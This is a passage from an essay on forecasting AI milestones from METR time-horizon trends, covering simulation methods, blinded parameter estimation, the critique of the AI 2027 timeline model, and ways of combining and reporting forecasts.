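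1. Give each parameter a range, with a probability for every part of it.
2. Draw one value for each parameter at random, according to those probabilities.
3. Put the values into the formula and write down the result.
4. Repeat this several thousand times.
5. Sort the results and read off the 10th percentile, the median and the 90th percentile.

One draw might give a doubling time of 5.2 months, a threshold of 600 hours and a starting value of 20 hours, which puts the milestone 25.5 months away. The next might give 3.4 months, 6,000 hours and 12 hours, which puts it 30.5 months away. A spreadsheet can run ten thousand draws in a few seconds.

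In the example, the doubling time has an 80% chance of being between 3 and 7 months, and the threshold has an 80% chance of being between 167 and 10,000 hours. The starting value is 16 hours, with a 95% chance of being within a factor of about 2.5 of the true value, which matches the width of METR's interval. All three follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, so twice the middle value is as likely as half of it. The time needed to reach the threshold then has a 10th percentile of about 13 months, a median of 28 and a 90th percentile of 51.

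This calculation draws each parameter independently, but the parameters are probably correlated. The starting value and the doubling time both rely on METR's results for recent models. If those results are too high, the starting value will be too high and the estimated doubling time too short, and both errors make the date too early. Similarly, if long tasks are hard for some reason that short tests don't reveal, growth may slow down and the threshold may need to be higher. In the extreme case, where a slow doubling time always comes with a high threshold and a low starting value, the 10th and 90th percentiles move from 13 and 51 months to about 8 and 71, while the median hardly changes.

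A real correlation would fall somewhere between these cases. The forecaster can include it by modeling the common cause. For example, they can draw an error for recent models' time horizons, then calculate both the starting value and the doubling time from the corrected results.

### A break in the trend

The simulation still assumes that the doubling time stays constant until the milestone, but there are reasons to think it could shorten or lengthen.

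*METR Time Horizons*, a post about the January update, argues that the fast growth trend will probably return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error on scored tasks) takes up a large share of spending on computing power. Companies could then no longer increase that share so quickly. A blind forecaster can use this argument, but not the median AGI forecast in the same sentence of the post.

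The trend could also speed up. In November 2026 METR published an investigation of how much AI is accelerating research at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own index of benchmark results had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8), and that METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. If time horizons sped up as much, a four-month doubling time would become about two months, and the middle cell would fall from 28 months to 15. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. The index also covers only one company, which may have been catching up with others.

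Suppose the forecaster gives a 70% chance that the trend continues, a 20% chance that growth runs at half the speed, and a 10% chance that it runs at twice the speed, with any change starting immediately. Each run of the simulation then draws one more random number to choose whether to multiply the wait by 1, 2 or ½. The possible change in speed mostly affects how late the milestone could be, raising the 90th percentile from 51 months to about 65 but the median only from 28 to 30.

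### The gap between the test and real work

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. They come with clear instructions, a computer can score them, and they require no knowledge of earlier conversations or a company's existing code. METR compares a task's length to the time a new hire or freelancer would need, since someone who already knows the project is often much faster. Time horizons also vary between kinds of work. On tasks that require using a computer by looking at its screen, they were 40 to 100 times shorter than on software tasks, so the forecast for a milestone that depends on such screen-based work would need five or six more doublings.

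Companies have begun to publish results from their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026, the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a human two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, up from 23% and 13% in March. The agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models.

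These figures allow only a rough estimate of the gap, because each curve is based on just two points. A curve like METR's, drawn through the middle of the two October bands, crosses 50% at about 2.2 hours, roughly a seventh of the 16 hours METR measured in March on an older model. The March bands give about 50 minutes, so the real-work time horizon doubled roughly every five months. If it kept doubling at that rate from 2.2 hours in October 2026, it would reach 2,000 hours in about 49 months, which is late 2030 instead of July 2028.

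Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds a much larger gap at 80% success. He estimates that AI completes tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google at that rate, and that benchmark-based estimates are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. He also argues that the gap is widening. The curves through OpenAI's bands give this some support, since their 80% points rise only from about 13 minutes in March to 16 in October. However, finding those points requires extending the curves far below the shortest band. Naam allows for the possibility that researchers sometimes gave the agents unclear or impossible tasks, which would make the agents look worse than they are.

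If the time horizon on real work stays at a seventh of the one on the test, reaching the milestone takes log₂(7), or about 2.8, more doublings. If the gap between them is growing, the forecaster also needs a longer doubling time.

| Version of the example | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three uncertain parameters | 13 months (April 2027) | 28 months (July 2028) | 51 months (June 2030) |
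| With a possible break in the trend | 12 months (March 2027) | 30 months (September 2028) | 65 months (August 2031) |
| With a break and a sevenfold gap | 21 months (December 2027) | 44 months (November 2029) | 90 months (September 2033) |

A forecaster can count the same doubt twice by mistake. They may have included 10,000 hours among the thresholds because they think tests overstate what AI can do, so a system would need to pass five-year tasks on a test before it could do one-year projects at work. Adding a separate gap between tests and real work would then delay the milestone a second time for the same reason. It's best to define the threshold as a length of real work and use the gap to account for tests overstating ability.

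### Estimating parameters without knowing the question

The forecaster knows what the parameters are for and may have a feeling about which date they should produce, which could bias the estimates. One solution is to have other people estimate the parameters without telling them the final question.

*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher et al., 2026) did this with language models. One AI agent read a forecasting question and wrote several smaller questions that would help answer it. Other agents then researched and forecast the smaller questions. The first agent was told that these "colleagues" did not know the main question, so each smaller question had to make sense alone, with every term defined. A final model received all these forecasts and gave a probability for the main question.

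On 500 questions about news and business, this reduced the average squared error of the probabilities (the Brier score, where lower is better) from 0.141 to 0.132. The improvement is modest and the intervals around the two scores overlap, although the version with smaller questions scored better in 94% of the resampled sets of questions. Bosse and colleagues compared forecasts with and without smaller questions, so the experiment doesn't show whether the secrecy helped. The gain might have come from the extra research, or from the agents doing some of it two days later.

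Forecasters can do the same with the time-horizon example. One colleague gets the January table, with the model names removed and the values in unnamed units, and estimates the quantity's doubling time over the next three years. Another asks several research engineers how long their largest self-contained project took, without mentioning AI. A third reads METR's account of its errors and gives a range for the starting value. Each writes the 10th and 90th percentiles before the median, gives a source or reason for each number, and hands in the result before anybody computes a date. The forecaster then combines the numbers.

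A blinded estimator, who doesn't know what a quantity measures, can extend its trend but can't consider why the trend might end, so the forecaster should ask somebody else about possible breaks. Many people who follow AI would also recognise METR's data from its shape, so they can't be blinded to what it measures. They can still estimate one parameter without knowing the others, which makes it harder for them to steer towards a particular date. A forecaster who works alone can partly reproduce this by estimating one parameter a day and leaving the formula until the end, but the temptation to adjust the numbers afterwards remains.

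### When splitting a question helps

Whether estimating several parts is better than guessing the whole depends on how well people know the parts. Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975) compared the two methods in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*. They randomly divided 151 people into two groups. One group estimated unfamiliar quantities directly, and the other answered a series of smaller questions from which the experimenters calculated the answer. The calculated answers were more accurate, especially for problems about which people knew little.

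In 1994, MacGregor and Armstrong reanalysed two earlier studies and then ran their own experiments, with 280 people and 10 problems. Splitting a problem helped when the answer was a very large number that people were very unsure about, but it often made estimates worse for other problems. MacGregor (2001) reviewed this evidence in *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* and recommended splitting a problem mainly when people are highly uncertain about the quantity.

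Splitting an estimate into parts improves it only if the errors in the parts are small enough. Suppose a direct guess is typically wrong by a factor of 10, and the forecaster can instead multiply three quantities, each typically wrong by a factor of 2. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the product is typically wrong by a factor of 2^√3, or about 3.3. But if each quantity is typically wrong by a factor of 5, the product is typically wrong by a factor of about 16, and the direct guess is better. If the errors all go in the same direction, they don't cancel, and three errors of a factor of 2 multiply to a factor of 8.

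People in these experiments estimated quantities that somebody could look up, such as national totals, so the results are indirect evidence about AI dates. In the example, people know the starting value and the past doubling time better than they know the date, so estimating those two separately probably helps. Nobody knows much about the threshold, and splitting the question doesn't change that, but it does let readers see which number is a guess and substitute their own if they disagree. If a parameter is even harder to estimate than the date, the forecaster should leave it out.

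### The objection about many stages

Splitting a forecast into events that must all happen can also make almost anything look improbable, because each added event lowers the product. Suppose someone lists six conditions for an AI system to complete year-long projects by 2030: investors keep paying, factories make enough chips, power companies supply enough electricity, developers find enough long tasks to train on, systems learn to keep track of their work, and running them stays affordable. If each seems 80% likely, multiplying the six probabilities gives 26%.

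Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. A well-known example is Nate Silver's article *Donald Trump's Six Stages of Doom* (2015), which described six hurdles between Trump and the Republican nomination. An even chance at each gave Trump about a 2% chance of the nomination, which he won the next year. His win doesn't prove that 2% was wrong, since unlikely things sometimes happen. But the calculation has two weaknesses that AI forecasts can easily share. People are reluctant to say that a stage is 97% likely, so each stage lowers the total by more than it should. They also tend to judge each stage as things stand today, instead of assuming that the earlier stages have succeeded.

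That assumption can make a large difference. If investors are still paying for ever larger systems in 2030, it's probably because AI is very profitable, in which case chipmakers and power companies have good reasons to expand. Suppose the first condition is 80% likely and each of the other five is 95% likely once the earlier ones hold. The probability that all six hold is then 62%, more than twice as high.

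Multiplying the stages' probabilities is itself correct. If a milestone requires six things, it can't be likelier than the least likely of them, and a forecaster who refuses to list the conditions may forget one. Listing only alternative routes can make the estimate too high. If five independent routes each have a 20% chance, there is a 67% chance that at least one will succeed, and an imaginative person can always think of a sixth. So the forecaster should estimate each stage on the assumption that the earlier ones succeeded, ask whether the milestone could happen without that stage, and compare the product with a direct estimate. If the two are far apart, one of them contains a mistake, and the forecaster should look for it.

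When forecasting a date, it is often better to treat a condition as a possible delay than as a stage that must be passed. An electricity shortage, for example, would probably postpone year-long AI projects without ruling them out forever. In the simulation, the forecaster could give the shortage a 20% chance of happening and, when it does, add a random delay of one to four years. Most of the simulated dates would stay the same and the rest would move later. Treating the shortage as a stage with an 80% chance of being passed would instead remove a fifth of the simulated futures.

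## How borrowed numbers get back into a model

A forecaster can define the milestone, avoid other people's dates and estimate every parameter, and still end up with somebody else's forecast. Most models have several parameters that nobody can measure precisely. One defensible set of values may give 2030 and another 2050, and someone who has heard that AGI will arrive around 2030 may feel more comfortable with the first.

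Borrowed numbers can get into a model in four ways, and each leaves a sign that readers can look for:

| What the forecaster does | Sign |
|---|---|
| Adjusts the parameters until the date looks acceptable | Several parameters changed after the first result, and most of the changes moved the date the same way |
| Keeps the default values of a published model | A value matches the original exactly, and the forecaster can't give a reason for it |
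| Builds in an assumption that fixes the answer | Large changes to the data barely move the date |
| Corrects the result by judgement | The final date differs from the calculated one, without a separate estimate for each correction |

Each of these signs gives readers a reason to ask for an explanation, but none proves that a forecaster borrowed anything. For example, new evidence might support an earlier date in five different ways.

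### Adjusting Cotra's parameters

Yudkowsky (2025), in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, argues that Open Philanthropy relied on timelines that were too long, and gives Cotra's biological anchors model as his example. In the discussion that followed, one participant recalled setting each parameter in Cotra's spreadsheet to a value he found more accurate. His median was about 2030, roughly twenty years earlier than hers. Another participant asked why he didn't admit that he had chosen parameters to match an intuition he started with, if the same model could give 2030 or 2050 equally well. He answered that he thought working with the model had changed his intuitions, though it was hard to be sure. He agreed that people tend to fit models to their intuitions, and said he embraced this because a model helps him express, refine and sometimes change what he already thinks.

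The question was fair, but the 20-year gap doesn't settle it, because a useful model should produce different dates for people who disagree about its inputs. Some changes to Cotra's values were also improvements, since algorithms turned out to progress much faster than she had assumed. The participant's answer doesn't settle it either, because he was relying on his memory of how his views had developed. A dated list of his parameter values, saved before he calculated the median, would have been much better evidence.

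Small adjustments can add up without any of them looking suspicious. Suppose five independent parameters contribute equally to the uncertainty about a date, and the forecaster shifts each by half a standard deviation toward an earlier date. If the uncertainties follow bell curves and their effects add up, each new value is at about the 31st percentile of its range, which few readers would question. But together the five changes move the median date to what used to be the 13th percentile. If the changes were unrelated to the date they produced, all five would push it in the same direction one time in 16.

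Forecasters can also bias a model even when every correction they make is right. Someone who expects AGI soon and gets 2070 will probably search the spreadsheet for errors, but may stop looking if the answer is 2032. Errors that make the date too early are therefore more likely to survive than errors that make it too late.

### Growth terms in the *AI 2027* forecast

The timelines forecast that accompanied *AI 2027* in April 2025 illustrates the other three problems. It estimated when a leading AI company would have a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of its two models was the extension of METR's time horizons described earlier. Lifland set the threshold in that model at 10 years, and his colleague Nikola Jurkovic at 1.5 months.

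In June 2025, titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, examined the code. The forecasters had given a probability of 40% to 45% to "superexponential" growth, which simply means growth that is faster than exponential. They used the shrinking doublings described earlier, each 10% shorter than the last, starting from a time horizon of 15 minutes and a first doubling of 4.5 months. The time needed for n doublings is then:

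45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

After 45 months the formula gives an infinite time horizon, and for later dates it gives no meaningful answer at all.

Going from 15 minutes to 10 working years takes about 16 doublings, or 37 months. If AI systems had started at 15 nanoseconds, which is 60 billion times shorter, reaching 10 working years would take 52 doublings but only 45 months, a delay of eight months. With a constant doubling time of 4.5 months, the delay would be more than 13 years. When a Reddit user ran the simulation from 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date was still mid-2026, according to titotal, although the median was 2035.

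In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2025) object that this test changes only one of two connected parameters. If doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable, a much weaker system should also take longer to complete its first doubling. They would lengthen the early doublings so that the doubling time is 4.5 months once the system reaches 15 minutes. By this rule, the first doubling from 15 nanoseconds would take about 16 years.

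That is a reasonable defence of the idea, but the original code didn't connect the two parameters, and this affects realistic cases too. If the true starting value was 7.5 minutes, the code would delay the 10-year milestone by less than a month, but by Lifland and Kokotajlo's reasoning the delay should be five months. Anyone who updated the starting value without changing the doubling time would have seen almost no effect, and might have concluded that the forecast was robust.

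The model also assumed that AI would increasingly speed up AI research in every simulated future, including those labelled "exponential". Readers who rejected the superexponential curve and looked only at the exponential one were therefore still looking at accelerating growth.

### The evidence for faster growth

The forecasters offered several arguments for superexponential growth, but none supported the 10% figure in particular. One was that companies had begun to release models sooner after training them, but titotal pointed out that this implies the opposite. If older models were ready long before their release, the gaps between models were longer than the gaps between their release dates, and recent progress was slower. Lifland agreed to remove the argument.

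Another argument for superexponential growth was METR's finding of a doubling time of 3.5 months for 2024–2025, compared with seven months since 2019. This finding relied on only a few AI models, and it could equally mean that progress had switched to a faster but steady rate, or that training AI systems to work on longer tasks had given a one-time boost. Peter Johnson, another critic of the model, added that the forecasters risked counting the evidence twice. If AI was already speeding up research, as the model assumed, that speedup could explain the faster trend without a separate superexponential term.

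The forecasters also argued that longer tasks require fewer new skills. They guessed that going from one-week to one-year tasks might be about half as hard as going from one-hour to one-week tasks. Each step takes roughly six doublings, and 0.9⁶ is about 0.53, so the guess matches the 10% figure. But it is still a guess, and titotal doubts it holds for language models, which can learn short tasks from many more examples and tutorials.

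Lifland and Kokotajlo concede that their reasoning was underdeveloped when they published the model. They now think superexponential growth deserves more weight than the 45% Lifland gave it, mainly because an AI that is better than humans at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. An exponential curve never reaches infinity, so growth would have to accelerate at some point. The argument is plausible if such an AI is possible, but it doesn't establish when the acceleration would start. The curve could stay close to exponential until AI can do projects that last several years, and by then AI would already have passed both forecasters' thresholds or come close to them.

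Past data can't settle the question because many different curves fit the data. titotal fitted two accelerating curves to METR's 11 data points. Both had three adjustable parameters and fitted about equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite time horizon and the other a time horizon of a few months. titotal then drew six curves, each based on a plausible view of which data points to trust. The superhuman coder arrived in less than a year on the fastest curve, in about ten years on a slower one, and never on the slowest. Lifland and Kokotajlo said they liked and agreed with this part of the critique.

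### Inherited values and corrections by judgement

Anyone who uses a published model has to examine all its assumptions, including the ones that look like technical details. In *The practical value of flawed models*, someone who experimented with the *AI 2027* code recalls setting the probability of superexponential growth to about zero because it looked suspicious, but missing several other problems that titotal later found. Someone who changes the most obviously doubtful number in a model may feel that the result is their own, even though the other defaults still influence it.

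Defaults can also carry an assumption from one part of a model to another. The forecasters' second, preferred model started its time-horizon calculation at a later date, when they expected the doubling time to have fallen to about three months. They lowered it partly because superexponential growth would have had an effect by then. But they also used the lower value in the exponential runs, so those runs included a speed-up they were supposed to exclude.

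The same model shows how judgement can replace a calculation. It began with the date when AI would match the best human score on RE-Bench, a METR test of AI research engineering. The forecasters fitted an S-shaped curve to past scores, which gave an 80% range for this date of early 2026 to early 2027. In the simulation, they used their own ranges instead. Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic's from August 2025 to November 2026. Lifland told titotal that the curve had informed their estimates. The write-up listed the estimates in a table. After finding the table, titotal withdrew an accusation of falsehood, but still thought readers would assume that the simulation used the fitted curve.

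The forecasters had to use some judgement here. When titotal let a computer choose the curve's upper limit, the fit implied that AI had almost stopped improving at RE-Bench. Lifland saw no reason to believe this, since the test's reference solutions already scored about twice as high. But forecasters who override a calculation should publish the calculated range, the range they used and the reason for the difference. They should have done the same for their final "all things considered" forecast, which allowed for geopolitics and the economy but, according to titotal, came with no further details. Readers can't check an unexplained shift in the whole distribution the way they could check a statement such as "a 10% chance of a war that delays the milestone by three years".

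### What the critique and the replies establish

titotal's critique shows that the forecast's early dates relied heavily on assumptions with little data behind them. It doesn't show that the dates were wrong or that the forecasters had copied them. Most of titotal's own six curves reach a superhuman coder within ten years, and titotal declined to propose another forecast, because any such attempt would probably be very shaky too.

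Lifland defended the use of judgement because he thought that simple extrapolation would leave out important influences on AI progress, and that publishing uncertain parameter estimates at least lets people see where a forecast comes from. He also admitted that he had probably fitted some parameters to his existing beliefs without meaning to, and that so many free parameters are a reason to distrust the forecast. But the model also changed the forecasters' beliefs. Lifland's timelines first became shorter and then somewhat longer, and Kokotajlo moved his median to 2028 largely because of the model. This is some evidence that they didn't just choose parameters to reproduce what they already believed.

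Publishing the model, rather than only a date, also let other people help correct it. Lifland and Kokotajlo report that fixing the problems raised by titotal and Johnson, along with a few they found themselves, moved the median in Lifland's version of the simpler model from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

Lifland's other defence was that the model was the least bad one available. That may be true, but it doesn't tell people how much to trust the model. Commenters on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* discussed the same problem with biological anchors, which one of them called the worst way to forecast AI except for all the others. Another replied that even the best available argument should hardly change anyone's mind if it is weak, because people would come up with weak arguments for any date.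 The first commenter thought that someone who starts with only vague opinions can reasonably learn a lot from an imperfect model, as long as it has some connection to reality. Both can be right, since how much a forecaster should learn from a model depends on how strong that connection is. A model whose result hardly responds to measurements deserves little weight, even if nobody has built a better one.

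### Measuring how much each assumption matters

The first test is to vary each assumption and calculate how much of the spread in the results it explains. The two growth curves and the two thresholds in the *AI 2027* forecast make a small example. Ignoring the effect of AI on research and a few smaller adjustments, the number of months from a time horizon of 15 minutes to each threshold is:

| | Threshold of 1.5 months | Threshold of 10 years |
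|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 4.5 months | 45 | 73 |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 29 | 37 |

1. The average of the four results is 46 months. They differ from it by −1, 27, −17 and −9 months, so their variance is (1 + 729 + 289 + 81)/4 = 275.
2. The rows average 59 and 33 months, each 13 months from the overall average. The choice of curve therefore contributes 13² = 169, or 61% of the variance.
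3. The columns average 37 and 55 months, each nine months from the overall average. The choice of threshold contributes 9² = 81, or 29%.
4. The remaining 25, or 9%, arises because the threshold matters more when the doubling time is constant.

The choice of curve thus explains about twice as much of the spread as an 80-fold disagreement over the length of task a superhuman coder must be able to complete. An honest summary of this small model would start with the curve. By comparison, in the nine dates calculated earlier from time horizons, the doubling time and the threshold each explain about 47% of the variance.

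With a larger model, the forecaster can fix one parameter at its middle value, run the simulation again and report how much the variance falls. The result depends on the range given to each parameter, and a parameter without a range will seem not to matter. In the original forecast, the 15-minute starting value and the 10% reduction were the same in every run. In a standard analysis, neither would have explained any of the spread, even though the 10% figure, which Lifland later gave a range, was one of the most influential numbers in the model. Readers should therefore look for fixed values first and vary those as well.

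### Starting the model in an earlier year

The next test is to start the model in the past, using only measurements that existed at the time, and compare its predictions with what happened. For example, METR's January 2026 values for GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet imply that time horizons doubled every 174 days between the two models. Extending this trend by 273 days predicts 178 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. METR measured 320 minutes, so the prediction was low, though just inside METR's interval.

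If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, starting from the same 174 days, the prediction is 184 minutes. That differs from the other prediction by only six minutes, although this curve reaches infinity in less than five years and the other never does. The test can show that a model doesn't fit past data, but nine months of data can't distinguish between these two.

Running the *AI 2027* forecast's model backwards revealed an error. The code included a multiplier for how much AI speeds up research, which was about 1.1 at the start of the simulation. When titotal ran the model back to 2022, the multiplier fell to about 0.6, which would mean that AI tools had made researchers much slower than they would have been without them. Jurkovic estimated that recent tools had made algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster.

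The cause was a mistake in how the code moved from the starting multiplier of 1.1 to 8.5, Lifland's estimate of the multiplier when the superhuman coder arrives. Halfway through, the code used the geometric mean of those two numbers, which is 3.06. Lifland had meant to take the geometric mean of the speed-ups alone, 0.1 and 7.5, and then add 1, which gives 1.87. The correct method can never produce a multiplier below 1. Fixing the mistake moved the median about nine months later. Lifland and Kokotajlo acknowledge that they hadn't tested how well the model matched past time horizons before publishing it, and that they were lucky the corrected superexponential curve fits as well as it does.

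*Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* argues that much of the dispute is about how closely a model has to match the past, and that titotal demands too much in several places. Early measurements of time horizons are noisy, and a model with six or more parameters could match 11 data points without predicting anything useful. A small mismatch is therefore weak evidence against a model. A multiplier that contradicts the forecaster's own estimate of the present is much stronger evidence, because at least one of the two must be wrong.

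### Bringing in a second person

The forecaster can also test their own parameters against someone else's blind estimates. If the forecaster's parameters give a median of 2031 and the second person's give 2044, the two can swap one parameter at a time to find which disagreement causes most of the 13-year gap, then compare their reasons for that one. If the medians agree, the forecaster can be more confident in the parameters but not in the model's structure, because both people used the same one.

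The *AI 2027* forecast included part of this test. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, supplied its own parameters for the model and got a median of 2032, while the authors' medians were 2027 and 2028. The result therefore moved by four to five years depending on who chose the parameters, but there is no evidence that FutureSearch chose its own without knowing the authors' results.

After the critique, Lifland tried a version of the test on himself. He estimated how difficult it would be for AI to double its time horizon at different lengths, without seeing what his answers implied for the formula. He already knew the model well, so he was only partly blind, but his answers still counted against his formula. They implied that it sped up growth too much at short time horizons compared with long ones. He couldn't find a better formula that was equally simple, so he kept it for the next model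 but lowered his central estimate of how much shorter each doubling is than the last from 10% to 8%. In the original model, this change alone would have moved the point of infinite growth from 45 months to 56.

He and Kokotajlo took a similar precaution when they checked the corrected multiplier. They collected six people's estimates of how much past AI models had sped up research before looking at what the multiplier implied about the past. Otherwise, they might have been tempted to choose estimates that made the model look good.

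### Freezing the parameters and recording changes

Before calculating a date, forecasters should save the model's code along with their written parameters, because the choice of curve can affect the date more than any parameter value. They can first test the code with invented values. For example, a doubling time of one year and a threshold eight times the starting value should give exactly three years. Testing this way lets them find mistakes before anyone has a reason to prefer one answer.

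A forecaster who finds a mistake after freezing the parameters corrects it and publishes a record of the change, with the old value, the new value, the reason, and the median before and after. An entry might read, "Algorithmic progress raised from 100% to 200% a year after new measurements; median moved from 2041 to 2037." The record should also include what prompted the forecaster to look, because a correction prompted by new data is easier to trust than one prompted by thinking 2041 was too late.

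Readers can then count how many changes moved the date each way. If the forecaster made eight corrections after seeing the first result and seven of them moved the date towards a famous forecast, readers should ask whether anyone looked equally hard for errors in the other direction. To prevent this imbalance, the forecaster can decide in advance to spend the same number of hours checking the model whatever date it gives.

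Sometimes the forecaster will still think the calculated date is wrong but be unable to say which parameter is responsible. This feeling may come from knowledge the model leaves out or from a number they heard years ago. They should publish the calculated date and their adjusted date side by side and say that the difference is a judgement.

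## When to look at other forecasts and how to combine them

Other people's forecasts are evidence, and a forecaster who never reads them will usually be less accurate than one who does. On Estimize, users who looked at the consensus made better individual forecasts than users who didn't. A researcher who has worked on AI for years may also know things that were never published, and a newcomer can benefit from that knowledge only by giving some weight to the researcher's forecast. A forecaster can use this evidence and still forecast independently by recording their own forecast before reading anyone else's.

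### What a second forecast adds

Suppose a forecaster's own median is 2045, with a typical error of 15 years, and a published forecast's median is 2033, with a typical error of 10 years. If the errors are independent and average zero, the most accurate weighted average weights each date by one over the square of its typical error. The forecaster's own date gets 31% of the weight and the published one gets 69%, for a combined date of about 2037. The combined forecast has a typical error of 8.3 years, lower than that of either forecast.

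The benefit shrinks quickly if the forecaster had already absorbed some of the published view. With a for the forecaster's typical error, b for the published forecast's and ρ for the correlation between the errors, the best weights are:

weight on own forecast = (b² − ρab) / (a² + b² − 2ρab)

weight on published forecast = 1 − weight on own forecast

With ρ = 0.5, the forecaster's own date should get only 14% of the weight, and combining the two dates reduces the typical error from 10 years to 9.8. At ρ = 0.67 the weight reaches zero, so the forecaster's date adds nothing to the published one. Nobody knows the typical errors of AGI forecasts, so nobody can calculate the actual weights. The formula still shows why the arguments for deference and independence are compatible. Reading the published forecast makes the forecaster more accurate, but they can improve on it only if they first worked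 separately.

A commenter on *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* cites a rule that people who start with no evidence about a claim should multiply their own odds by the other person's. If one person gives a milestone a 60% chance of arriving by 2035 (odds of 3 to 2) and another gives it 70% (7 to 3), the product is 21 to 6, or 78%. The result is higher than both forecasts because each person has separate evidence pointing the same way. If they had read the same three papers, a probability between 60% and 70% would be more sensible.

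The commenter also notes that people use "deference" for different things. Suppose someone who gives the milestone a 90% chance hears an expert say 70%. Adopting the expert's number gives 70%, averaging the two gives 80%, and multiplying the odds gives about 95%. "I updated on the expert's view" could describe any of these, so a forecaster should say which one they did.

### Reporting two numbers

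A forecaster can separate what they learned from other people's reasons from what they took on trust by reading in a fixed order:

1. Record the blind forecast and freeze the model.
2. Read other people's methods and arguments, with the dates removed. Record a revised forecast and say which arguments changed it. This is the independent impression.
3. Read the dates. Record another forecast and say whose estimates you gave weight to and roughly how much. This is the all-things-considered view.

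For example, a forecaster's median might start at 2045, move to 2041 because of someone else's argument about AI speeding up its own development, and then move to 2037 in deference to several well-informed people who expect the milestone sooner. The forecaster should publish 2041 and 2037, and keep 2045 available for anyone who wants to check how much the reading changed the forecast.

Keeping the independent impression also makes it easier to update on new evidence. Another commenter on Clarke's post describes people who throw out their own model and adopt an expert's estimate because they expect it to be better. They may become slightly more accurate, but they no longer know how new evidence should change the number. If AI progress slows next year, they have to wait for the expert to revise the date because they have no model of their own to recalculate it. The same commenter warns that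 the two views tend to blur together over time, so it helps to write both down with dates.

Some forecasters already publish more than one number. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed*, a 2026 update from the *AI 2027* team, gives Kokotajlo's all-things-considered distribution and, in a separate table, the raw outputs of the team's model. The difference between the two includes both deference to other people and whatever the forecaster thinks the model leaves out, so anyone who wants readers to know how much they deferred has to report that separately.

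In 2020, fourteen people posted their probability distributions for human-level AI in one LessWrong thread. There was no blind first step, so they could look at the distributions already there. One participant said it would be informative to have each person's distribution from before they saw anyone else's, and another made after taking the others into account. He suspected that many of the pairs would look quite different.

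Another user then built such a combination for him. It gave 25% of the weight to his own model of AI progress, 60% to another participant's forecast, and 15% to AGI arriving after 2100 or never. His median moved from 2046 to 2040. Because he had posted his original forecast, readers could see how much it changed and why. In the rest of the thread, only a few people publicly changed their minds, and readers couldn't tell how much anyone had adjusted before posting.

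### Delphi, IDEA and the persuasion tournament

Several formal procedures start with a private estimate from each participant. The oldest is the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed in the 1950s. A coordinator sends the same questions to a panel of experts, who answer without knowing what the others think. The coordinator then sends everyone a summary, usually the median and the range of the middle half of the answers, along with the experts' reasons, kept anonymous. The experts revise their answers, and they repeat the process until the answers stop changing much.

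Anonymity keeps a famous or senior expert from dominating a Delphi panel, but every panelist still sees the median. If the panel ends in close agreement, its members may have learned something, or they may just have moved to the middle, as the students in Lorenz and colleagues' experiment did. The coordinator should publish the first-round answers so that readers can investigate which happened.

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate) combines experts' estimates without requiring them to agree. Each expert first researches the question and privately gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess and a level of confidence in the range. The experts then see everyone's anonymised estimates and discuss them, partly to find out whether they understood the question in the same way. Each then makes a second private estimate, which can be the same as the first,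 and the coordinator averages the second estimates.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used a similar process on a larger scale. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts worked through four stages in 2022. They first forecast alone, then worked in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, and later in mixed teams. In the last stage, they read another team's summary of its arguments.

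| Procedure | Before the first estimate | Before later estimates | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | The question and background material | A summary of the panel's answers, with anonymous reasons | Usually the median of the last round |
| IDEA | The question and whatever each expert finds | Everyone's anonymised estimates, then a discussion | An average of the second private estimates |
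| Persuasion tournament | The question and background material | Forecasts and arguments from similar people, then from the other group, then another team's summary | Separate medians for superforecasters and experts |

The tournament's participants could earn money for persuading others, but few changed their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 1%. The largest disagreements were about AI. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) concludes that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion.

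So people can exchange forecasts for months without herding. They may have had good reasons for their original views, but several participants suggest that people didn't take in much of what others wrote. One recalls that feedback often took more than a week to arrive, and by then he had forgotten the details. He also found many notes hastily written and hard to read, and described his teammates as "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames". Another thought written comments were the wrong format for such complicated questions and wished for calls. A third wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn. In addition, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

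The first stage wasn't fully blind either, because some participants had probably come across the same earlier estimates. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of the effective altruism community, where forecasts of AI risk are a common subject. One of the institute's employees says that most of the experts had views on these topics before they joined. The first stage is still useful as a record of what people believed before they talked to one another.

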